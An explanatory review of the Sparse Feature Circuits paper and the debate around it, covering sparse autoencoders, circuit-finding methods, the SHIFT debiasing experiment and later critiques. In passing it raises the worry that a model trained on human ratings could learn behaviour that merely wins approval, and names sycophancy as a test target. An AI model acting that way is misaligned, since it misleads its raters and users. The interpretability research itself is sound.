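# Sparse Feature Circuits (Marks et al., March 2024) and its reception on the Alignment Forum

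## What the paper set out to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed explaining a language model's behaviour through small networks of internal parts that a person can understand. They then used one of these explanations to repair a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. The repair became the paper's best-known result, and researchers have since disagreed about how much it proves.

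A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that change it step by step. The list at any point is called an activation, and each entry in it is a neuron. The layers change the list using attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which work on each token separately. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they stand for.

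### Why single units are hard to read

Working out what each neuron in a model is for mostly fails, because many neurons are active on several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An investigator who finds that a polysemantic neuron matters for some output learns very little, since any of these things could have switched it on, and switching it off interferes with all of them.

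The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but text contains far more than 512 things worth tracking. Because most of those things are absent from any given sentence, a network can give each one its own direction and let the directions overlap a little, and the overlap rarely causes problems. Each neuron is then part of many directions.

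Bricken and colleagues found that training can favour neurons with mixed meanings even without any overlap. Their example is a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model sees four kinds of input equally often, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model can give that kind's token a probability of 1, but it has to split its probability among three tokens for the other kinds, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. From this and their own failed attempts to redesign language models to have clean neurons, they concluded that this approach would not work and that it was better to look for other units inside ordinary models.

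Marks and colleagues count attention heads as polysemantic too. Earlier work on circuits, the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours, often stopped at the coarse level of whole heads, for instance by tracing a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt to certain heads. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Marks and colleagues show such a circuit and ask, "Now what?" Someone with a list of important heads still doesn't know what information the heads carry or which of them to change.

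Researchers could already find readable directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether a model represents the tone of restaurant reviews, a researcher might collect its activations on a thousand reviews, label each review favourable or unfavourable, and fit a weighted sum of neurons that separates the two groups. A good fit shows that the activations contain this information. But the researcher had to think of the question beforehand and have the labels. In the first version of their paper, Marks and colleagues objected that methods of this sort "demand that researchers begin with the answer". This is a serious handicap for explaining behaviour that nobody expected.

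### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that looks for readable directions without any labels. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

- x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. In Pythia-70M, the small open model that Marks and colleagues studied first, d is 512.
- Each vᵢ is a feature, a direction of length one in the same space, which the SAE learns during training. The SAEs for Pythia-70M have 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which makes 32,768 for each component of the model.
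- fᵢ(x) is a number for how active feature i is on the token at hand. It is never negative, and for nearly all features on any one token it is zero.
- b is a constant vector, the same for every input.
- ε(x) is the SAE error: whatever the other terms fail to reproduce. It makes the equation exact by definition.

To get the feature activations, the SAE multiplies x (less a constant) by a matrix, adds another constant and sets every negative result to zero. It then adds up the features in those amounts, plus b, and the result is the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrix, the constants and the features so as to minimise, over a very large number of activations,

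loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. With λ at zero, the SAE can use thousands of features on every token and reconstruct x very closely, but nothing pushes each feature towards a single meaning. At a higher λ, activating one more feature lowers the loss only if it removes more squared error than λ times its activation. Strong patterns that recur across many texts meet this condition, but much of the fine detail does not and ends up in ε(x).

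Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) observed this trade-off in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately, but an SAE with no penalty lost the sparse SAEs' advantage in isolating a behaviour. They also explain that the feature vectors must have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller, without making the sum any sparser.

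In the first version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, SAE errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, which Marks and colleagues considered fairly large. They included the errors as separate parts of their circuits so that readers can see how much of a behaviour the features don't explain.

The loss has no term for interpretability or for the model's predictions, so researchers have to check after training whether people can name the learned directions and whether the model uses them.

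### What features had shown by early 2024

Bricken and colleagues checked both on a one-layer language model. They trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of its MLP block and focused on a set of 4,096 features. One of these features is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic script, and the one that tracks the feature best is active on a mixture of non-English languages.

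The researchers ablated the feature to test whether the model used it. Ablating part of a network means setting it to zero, or to its average value, and observing what changes. Without the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence about one feature, but the researchers say they picked their detailed examples because they were easy to analyse. They relied on ratings for the broader claim. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, reports that a human evaluator scored features far above neurons without knowing which was which.

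Cunningham and colleagues worked with models of several layers, among them Pythia-70M, and automated the rating. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods, though the gap shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The scores were modest. For the first five features in one layer, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and a feature described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Interpretable" therefore meant easier to describe than the alternatives, and the descriptions could still be quite inaccurate.

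The same study came closer to a practical test when the researchers edited a model's activations to change its answer on sentences such as one in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. They needed to edit fewer SAE features than principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) to get the same effect. This is still a comparison between ways of decomposing a model, and it doesn't show that the features would help anyone with a problem outside interpretability.

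In early 2024, people could label SAE features and show that some of them affected a model's output, but there was little evidence that features helped with a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues offered their method as a possible foundation for later work. Anthropic hoped that features would "eventually" let it monitor and steer its models. Bricken and colleagues said they had searched for an easily measured sign of a good SAE and found nothing satisfactory, so they used a mix of indicators, including inspecting the features and judging whether they made sense. A downstream task would give a score that does not depend on anyone's judgment of what looks meaningful.

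In the month the paper appeared, Anthropic's interpretability team also posted preliminary notes in *Circuits Updates* (2024) on finding circuits with features. The team asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, weakened one premise of all this work. It reported that the neurons inside MLP blocks are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of any activation, so the finding covers only some of the units they had in mind. Still, it makes the blanket claim that neurons are useless for circuit work hard to defend.

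### The three contributions

Marks and colleagues began with a method for finding sparse feature circuits. The method treats SAE features and SAE errors as parts of the model and keeps those with the largest effect on a chosen behaviour. They tested it on subject-verb agreement.

To show that feature circuits could be useful, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The method is meant to stop a classifier from relying on unintended signals, which are properties that predict the training labels but that the classifier's makers don't want it to use. For example, if every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can get a perfect score using only the ground. The standard remedy is disambiguating data, labelled examples in which the two cues point to different answers, such as cows on sand and camels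 on grass. Marks and colleagues write that nearly all earlier methods need such examples. With SHIFT, a person instead inspects the features that the classifier relies on and ablates those unrelated to the task. In the paper's own test, the classifier is supposed to predict profession, and gender is the unintended signal.

Disambiguating data could be missing in realistic settings. Marks and colleagues point to datasets in which each class comes from a different source, and to a worry about advanced models that learn from human ratings. If the raters can judge only the easier problems, good behaviour and behaviour that merely wins approval may earn the same ratings throughout training, and no labelled example would distinguish them.

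The remaining contribution is a pipeline that finds circuits without anyone choosing the behaviours. A clustering method groups similar predictions, such as commas in dates, from a large body of text, and the circuit method then runs on each group. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits. The authors say that how to evaluate them is an open problem, and this part of the paper is best read as a demonstration of scale.

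### Authors and versions

The paper has six authors: Samuel Marks, David Bau and Aaron Mueller of Northeastern University, Eric Michaud of MIT, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, and Can Rager, an independent researcher. They posted the first version on arXiv on 28 March 2024. All the experiments in that version used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model that is tiny compared with deployed language models. The authors said the main obstacle to using larger models was training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and they expected other groups to release SAEs that anyone could use.

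Within months of the original paper, on 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The revised paper, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, uses these SAEs to repeat the agreement and SHIFT experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a model with more than two billion parameters. It still runs the unsupervised pipeline only on Pythia-70M. The authors presented this version as a talk at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, on 26 April 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later released *Gemma Scope 2*, which has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

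Marks posted about the result on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2024. The forum is a website for research on keeping powerful AI in line with human values. Only a small, vetted membership can post there without review, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. The team behind LessWrong, a web forum with a lower bar for taking part, built and runs the site. Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*).

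## How a feature circuit is found and checked

Marks and colleagues begin by replacing the activation of each component that has an SAE with the sum of the SAE's features, a constant and the SAE's error. This sum exactly equals the original activation, so the model's output does not change. But each feature's activity is now a separate number that a researcher can alter to see how the output changes.

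Each feature at each token is a node, and so is the SAE error of each component. Pythia-70M has 19 SAEs with 32,768 features each, so there are more than 600,000 candidate nodes per token. The rest of the method is a search for the few that matter to one behaviour.

Marks and colleagues hold the SAE error constant when they calculate a feature's effect. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so if a program recomputed it after changing a feature, the new error would cancel the change, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

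### Estimating the effect of a node

The researchers first choose a number m that measures the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, they compare the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers" and take m = log P("are") − log P("is"). A model that knows the grammar gives a low m for the first input and a high m for the second. They call the first input clean and the second the patch. The indirect effect of a node a is

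IE(m; a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

They run the model on "The teacher", set the node to its value on "The teachers", and record how much m changes. A large change means the node accounts for much of the difference in m between the singular and plural inputs.

This calculation takes a new run of the model for every node, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It measures the slope of m with respect to the node at the clean value and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the patch value:

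IE_atp = ∇ₐm at a_clean × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every node. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over N points between the two values:

IE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α [∇ₐm at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch] × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here α takes the values 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N, and Marks and colleagues use N = 10. (The formula in the first version of the paper lacks the 1/N.) The amount of computation grows with N and with the depth of the model, because the method cannot process two nodes together when one feeds into the other.

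A toy example, not from the paper, shows how the estimates can differ. Let m(a) = a², with a clean value of 0 and a patch value of 2.

- The true effect is 2² − 0² = 4.
- Attribution patching uses the slope of a² at 0, which is 0, so its estimate is 0 × 2 = 0.
- Integrated gradients uses the slopes at 2, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2. Their average is 2.2, so the estimate is 2.2 × 2 = 4.4.

The last estimate is a little high because the ten points include the patch value but not the clean one. With a hundred points it would be 4.04.

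Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and in the early layers of the residual stream, the running total to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. It also underestimates the effect in the toy case, because m is flat near the clean value and steep further away. Integrated gradients corrected much of the underestimation, and the paper's circuits use this method.

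When data come without pairs, the researchers set the patch value to zero and measure the effect of removing the node from the model. They found the gender-profession classifier's 67-feature circuit this way.

### From nodes to a circuit

The researchers average each node's estimated effect over the examples and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If the examples all follow one template, a feature counts as a separate node at each word position. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond from one passage to the next, so the researchers add up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging.

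Marks et al. then score the links between nodes. The effect of a link from node u to a later node d is the change in m that u causes by acting on d directly, with every node between them held at its clean value. They estimate this effect by multiplying three quantities: how strongly m responds to d, how strongly d responds directly to u, and how much u changes between the clean and patch inputs. They then use a second threshold to remove the weak links.

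No rule determines the thresholds. A lower threshold gives a circuit that accounts for more of the behaviour but takes longer to read. Marks and colleagues say they chose theirs by hand to keep the labelling manageable. For one Pythia circuit, they used 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for links.

### Testing the circuits on subject-verb agreement

The main test covers four kinds of sentence opening. The simplest is "The parents", after which the model has to prefer "are" to "is". In "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like", other words separate the subject from its verb. In "The athlete that the managers", the next verb has to agree with "managers".

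To check a circuit C, the researchers run the model with every node outside C set to its average value and see how much of the behaviour is left. They call the result faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. It is (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅)), where m is the metric for the behaviour, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all nodes ablated, meaning set to their averages. If m is 3 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. Completeness measures whether anything outside the circuit can also produce the behaviour. The researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest and apply the same formula. The ideal score is 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

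About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers ran the same method on neurons, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. In the test of completeness, ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the models' performance, while doing the same damage with neurons meant ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

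These are large gaps, but SAE errors make the faithfulness figures hard to compare. An SAE error in Pythia is a vector of 512 numbers, yet it counts as one node, just as a single-number neuron does. A feature circuit with few nodes can therefore include a lot of unexplained activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and also report circuits without errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate harm, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. The completeness result is less open to this objection because it held even when the researchers left every SAE error in place.

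The test has two other gaps. It scores only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. It also ablates nodes but not the links between them, so the arrows in the published diagrams are supported only by the estimates.

### Reading the circuits

Marks and colleagues labelled the nodes in circuits for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", where the verb must agree with "girl". They found two routes to the right verb in both models. In one, features active on singular or plural nouns feed into features that promote verbs of the same number. In the other, features that mark the start and end of the clause help carry the subject's number past "the teacher sees". Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase with a plural head,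 except on singular nouns inside it.

In both models, the circuit for phrases like "near the cars" shares over 85 percent of its features with this one. Researchers could find this overlap by reading the circuits, but not from the models' answers alone.

However, the circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21. They contain 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, because the researchers set the thresholds to keep the labelling short. A faithfulness of 0.21 is surprisingly low for the Pythia circuit, given that about 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour on average across the four sentence types. The two-route account may well be correct for the behaviour it covers, but that is about a fifth of the total, and some of its nodes are SAE errors that nobody can interpret directly.

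The researchers also asked people to rate how interpretable individual Pythia features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens and passages on which each unit was most active, along with the predictions that changed most when the researchers ablated it.

| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
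| Top 30 for the gender-profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Raters scored features well above neurons in every row of the table, and they scored the features that mattered to a task above random ones. The raters are called crowdworkers in the paper, but they came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues say this certainly influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably have disagreed more. They also noticed that raters often described a feature by its topic and missed its grammar, writing "text about politics" where "plural nouns" would have been right. This may partly explain why the agreement features scored lower than the classifier's.

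### Circuits for behaviours nobody chose

In the unsupervised pipeline, a clustering algorithm picks the behaviours. The researchers took passages from The Pile, a large public text collection, and kept the points where Pythia-70M predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence. They discarded cases where the model could have copied a pair of tokens from earlier in the passage. They represented each remaining prediction as a vector, such as the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its parameters, and grouped predictions with similar vectors.

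One of the resulting clusters contains sequences that count upwards, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". Its circuit has two kinds of features. Some promote the successor of almost any number or letter, while others are much narrower and respond when a word that earlier preceded a 3 appears again. Together they lead the model to predict 4. Marks and colleagues found a similar mixture in a cluster about predicting the word "to", where the model has separate mechanisms for phrases like "excited to" and "asked us to".

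These are two labelled examples from thousands of circuits, most of them unlabelled. There is no figure for how many clusters correspond to a real behaviour or how many circuits are faithful. Marks and colleagues say that circuits are hard to judge without a downstream task.

### A stronger test for neurons

The case for using features instead of neurons depends on how well neurons can perform, and Arora and colleagues argue that the original comparison used the wrong neurons. An MLP block expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and then compresses the list into an output. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the output as neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the longer list inside the block. They suggest that these inner neurons work better because applying the function to each one separately makes single neurons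 more likely to take on distinct roles, whereas nothing in the architecture favours the output coordinates in this way.

They used the same agreement benchmark and built on the original code, but with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a public set of SAEs for it. Switching from outputs to inner neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits. They closed this gap with another estimation method, RelP (relevance patching). It holds the nonlinear parts of each step fixed at their values on the given input, and then requires only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

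Switching from outputs to inner neurons also made circuits about a hundred times smaller in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the original comparison. Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 neurons in that model, so the same reduction would leave about 500, the size of their feature circuit. This estimate is rough because the two papers build their circuits from different components, but it suggests that much of the original gap in size came from the choice of neurons.

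Arora and colleagues say their circuits, though small, still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Changing groups of these neurons mostly had the expected effects. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. SAE features may still be easier to read, but the low interpretability ratings for neurons in the original paper don't establish this, because that comparison didn't use these inner neurons.

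In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and measured how much the circuits overlapped. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, typically 89 percent of an example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. For inner neurons the figure was 4 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were only slightly more consistent than neurons. Marks and colleagues build their circuits by averaging over many examples, so these circuits may describe few of the examples well. The problem may be milder for their agreement templates, which were less varied than Li and Subramani's six tasks, which included addition and science questions.

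The same experiments gave a better result on specificity. Ablating a task's own feature circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did, by an average of 28.3 percent of the original accuracy. The gap was 29.7 percent for neurons, and there was no gap for heads or blocks. So features isolate a task much better than whole components do, but no better than neurons. Li and Subramani describe the feature results as preliminary.

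They also compared RelP with a variant of integrated gradients. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks shared only 23 percent of all the parts that appeared in either. Circuits that the integrated gradients variant found for two different tasks shared more, at 56 percent. A circuit therefore depends partly on the estimation method, and a good faithfulness score does not make it the only possible account of a behaviour.

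### Related ways of finding circuits

Anthropic's notes from the same month as the paper use nearly the same estimate on a smaller scale. The team used one sentence, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and one SAE in the middle of an 18-layer model. For each feature active on "Jordan", they multiplied its activity by the slope of the difference between the model's scores for "basketball" and "golf". Apart from the sign, this is attribution patching with zero as the patch value. The top feature was active on words such as "layup" and "point guard", and the team then looked for attention heads that turn this feature into basketball-related predictions. They offered the technique as a quick way to start an investigation. Marks and colleagues went further by placing SAEs throughout the model, keeping the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and testing whole circuits on new sentences.

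Both approaches estimate links from gradients on particular inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) object in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such links may not hold on other inputs. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, the estimate does not show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general picture but hides how much the link matters in any one of them.

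Their alternative is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network that they train to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one is then the earlier feature's activity on the current input multiplied by a term that depends only on the trained weights, and so is the same for every input. In a blind comparison, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. Transcoders also balanced sparsity against accuracy at least as well as SAEs, although the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and not on SAEs. However, a transcoder only approximates the block it replaces, and the analysis takes as given which tokens the attention heads attend to.

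Other researchers have used feature circuits to study harder tasks. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-1 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". They report that the original method "did not work out of the box". To make it work, they grouped tokens by their role in the prompt and measured the model's performance on every example pair after the first, not just the last. They also used transcoders for the MLP blocks.

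With these changes, circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. The researchers found task-detecting features, which are active when an example pair has just shown the task, and task-executing features, which are active on the arrow, just before the model has to carry out the task. Ablating the task-detecting features made the task-executing features much less active, which supports the proposed link between them. But the search covered only the last 8 of the model's 18 layers, partly because effect estimates were less accurate in the earlier ones. Marks and colleagues had also found that estimates were less accurate in the earlier layers of a model one-thirtieth the size.

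An interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, drops the effect threshold. Its method places SAEs at intervals in the residual stream only, which avoids training them for every layer, and uses optimisation to decide which features to keep. According to the report, this finds circuits much more effectively than applying a threshold to attribution patching or integrated gradients.

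## SHIFT and the gender-profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They kept only professors and nurses and drew two sets from these biographies. The ambiguous set, used for training, has only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The balanced set, used for testing, has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The task is to produce a profession classifier without using any labels from the balanced set.

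The classifier is a linear probe on a language model. The researchers averaged one layer's residual stream activations over all the tokens in each biography, then fit a logistic regression to the averages. In Pythia-70M they used layer 4 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous data. In Gemma-2-2B many layers did equally well, so they consulted the balanced set for this one choice. They picked layer 22, where the ordinary probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

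### The procedure

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features with the largest indirect effect on the classifier's loss, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that it gives to the correct label.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If the ablation has damaged the classifier, retrain it on the same ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model.

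Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves using Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a feature is most active and the words it promotes. One feature they ablated is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". One feature they kept is active on nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit.

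The inspection uses extra text but no extra labels. Nobody has to suspect gender beforehand, since a person who reads the list of features will see it there. That person does have to know what the classifier is for.

### What it scored

The figures below are percentages on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender when "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A perfect profession classifier would score 50 on it. Worst-group accuracy is the profession accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

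| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
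| Random feature ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

An original profession accuracy of 61.9 percent looks like a weak classifier, but it hides two very different numbers. Let a be the profession accuracy on the people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses), and c the accuracy on those who go against it. Each kind makes up half of the balanced set, so profession accuracy is

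P = (a + c) / 2

For people who fit the pattern, a correct answer on profession is also correct on gender. For the others, it is wrong on gender. Gender accuracy is therefore

G = (a + 1 − c) / 2

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives a = P + G − ½ and c = P − G + ½. With P = 0.619 and G = 0.874, a is about 99 percent and c about 24 percent. The original classifier is nearly perfect on people who fit the pattern but wrong on about three quarters of the rest, so it mostly relies on gender. After SHIFT with retraining, a falls four points to about 95 percent, and c rises almost 67 points to about 91 percent.

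Ablation alone worked much less well in Gemma. It removed the bias, since gender accuracy fell to 51.5 percent, but profession accuracy also fell, from nearly 100 percent to about 78, because the edited model had lost much of what the probe used to recognise professions. Retraining restored profession accuracy without bringing the bias back, so this optional step was essential on the larger model.

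The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels, and SHIFT with retraining essentially matches it. The two "skylines" use the balanced set to choose what to ablate, which SHIFT is not allowed to do. The feature skyline ablates the circuit features that contribute most to gender accuracy, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. In Pythia, ablating the features chosen by human judges worked as well as this on average and better on the worst group, while in Gemma it worked somewhat less well. Ablating the same number of random features had no effect.

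The neuron skyline did badly in both models, and in Gemma it made the classifier worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most responsible for gender also help with profession. They had planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. As in the agreement experiments, none of the neurons tested were inner MLP neurons.

Concept bottleneck probing is the most serious competitor to SHIFT in the table because it uses no SAE. Sparse Feature Circuits uses 20 keywords related to the task, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". It measures how similar each biography's activations are to the model's representation of each keyword, then trains a probe on those 20 similarities alone. On Gemma this reached 90.2 percent, well above SHIFT without retraining and about five points below SHIFT with retraining. Like SHIFT, the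 method needs no labels that separate gender from profession. It does require someone to list words for the intended signal, which is easy for nurses and professors but harder for a vaguer goal.

### Solving the task with words

A classifier for this task may need very little of a language model's computation. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Tim Hua found that ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the SAE on Pythia's embedding, the vector that the model assigns to each token before any layer has processed it. An embedding feature can only respond to which token is present, because the model has not yet combined information from different tokens.

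| Features ablated, no retraining | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 others | 84.0 | 58.5 |

Ablating ten features that detect single tokens removed nearly as much bias as ablating the full set of 55. Ablating only the other 45 also removed a good deal of bias, raising worst-group accuracy from 24.4 to 58.5 percent. But many of those 45 may be word detectors too, since Marks and colleagues describe the Pythia circuit as containing many nodes that simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

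Hua then tried a method without SAEs. He deleted pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on layer 1 of Pythia with the ambiguous set. It reached 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent on the worst group, both slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. Deletion gave only 86.5 percent on layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put their probe, so its success depends on the layer. Hua also trained a probe directly on a different model's embeddings of the remaining words, using none of that model's layers, and got 92.7 percent.

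Deletion works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem and the unintended signal is confined to a short list of words. SHIFT doesn't require that prior knowledge, an advantage Marks also pointed out in his reply. Within those limits, the deletion result means that the 93.1 percent score loses most of its value as evidence. A method that could find and remove only individual words would have scored about as well, so the score can't show that SAE features capture anything more abstract.

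Hua's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He says the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT or any similar method, but that his results do not show that SHIFT is a bad method. He asks for tests on concepts that matter for safety, such as separating correctness from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### From SHIFT to a benchmark

Some broader tests already existed, though their purpose was to compare SAEs with one another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added a dataset of Amazon reviews in which a product's category and the reviewer's sentiment play the parts of profession and gender. The score is

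S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended label, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means that the ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means all of it. There is no retraining. Put into this formula, the original SHIFT results without retraining come to (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, for Pythia and about 0.30 for Gemma.

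The same study had reported the embedding result that Hua later replicated, with 86 percent for the embedding alone against 88 percent for all locations. It also found that a single SAE of a newer type, at layer 4, reached 90 percent. SHIFT therefore doesn't need SAEs throughout the model or access to the embedding. But a layer-4 feature can still track particular words, so this result doesn't answer the objection about the dataset.

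Karvonen and colleagues found that their Gemma probes often had the opposite bias, mostly learning profession even when gender predicted the labels perfectly. On professors and nurses, the biased probe scored 86 percent for profession and 64 percent for gender. To get a useful test, they had to ablate profession features and measure the improvement in gender classification. The strength of the bias also depended on training settings such as batch size. The heavy bias of the Gemma classifier in the original paper is thus partly due to the choice of layer 22, and a developer who wasn't trying to produce a biased probe might have ended up with a less biased one.

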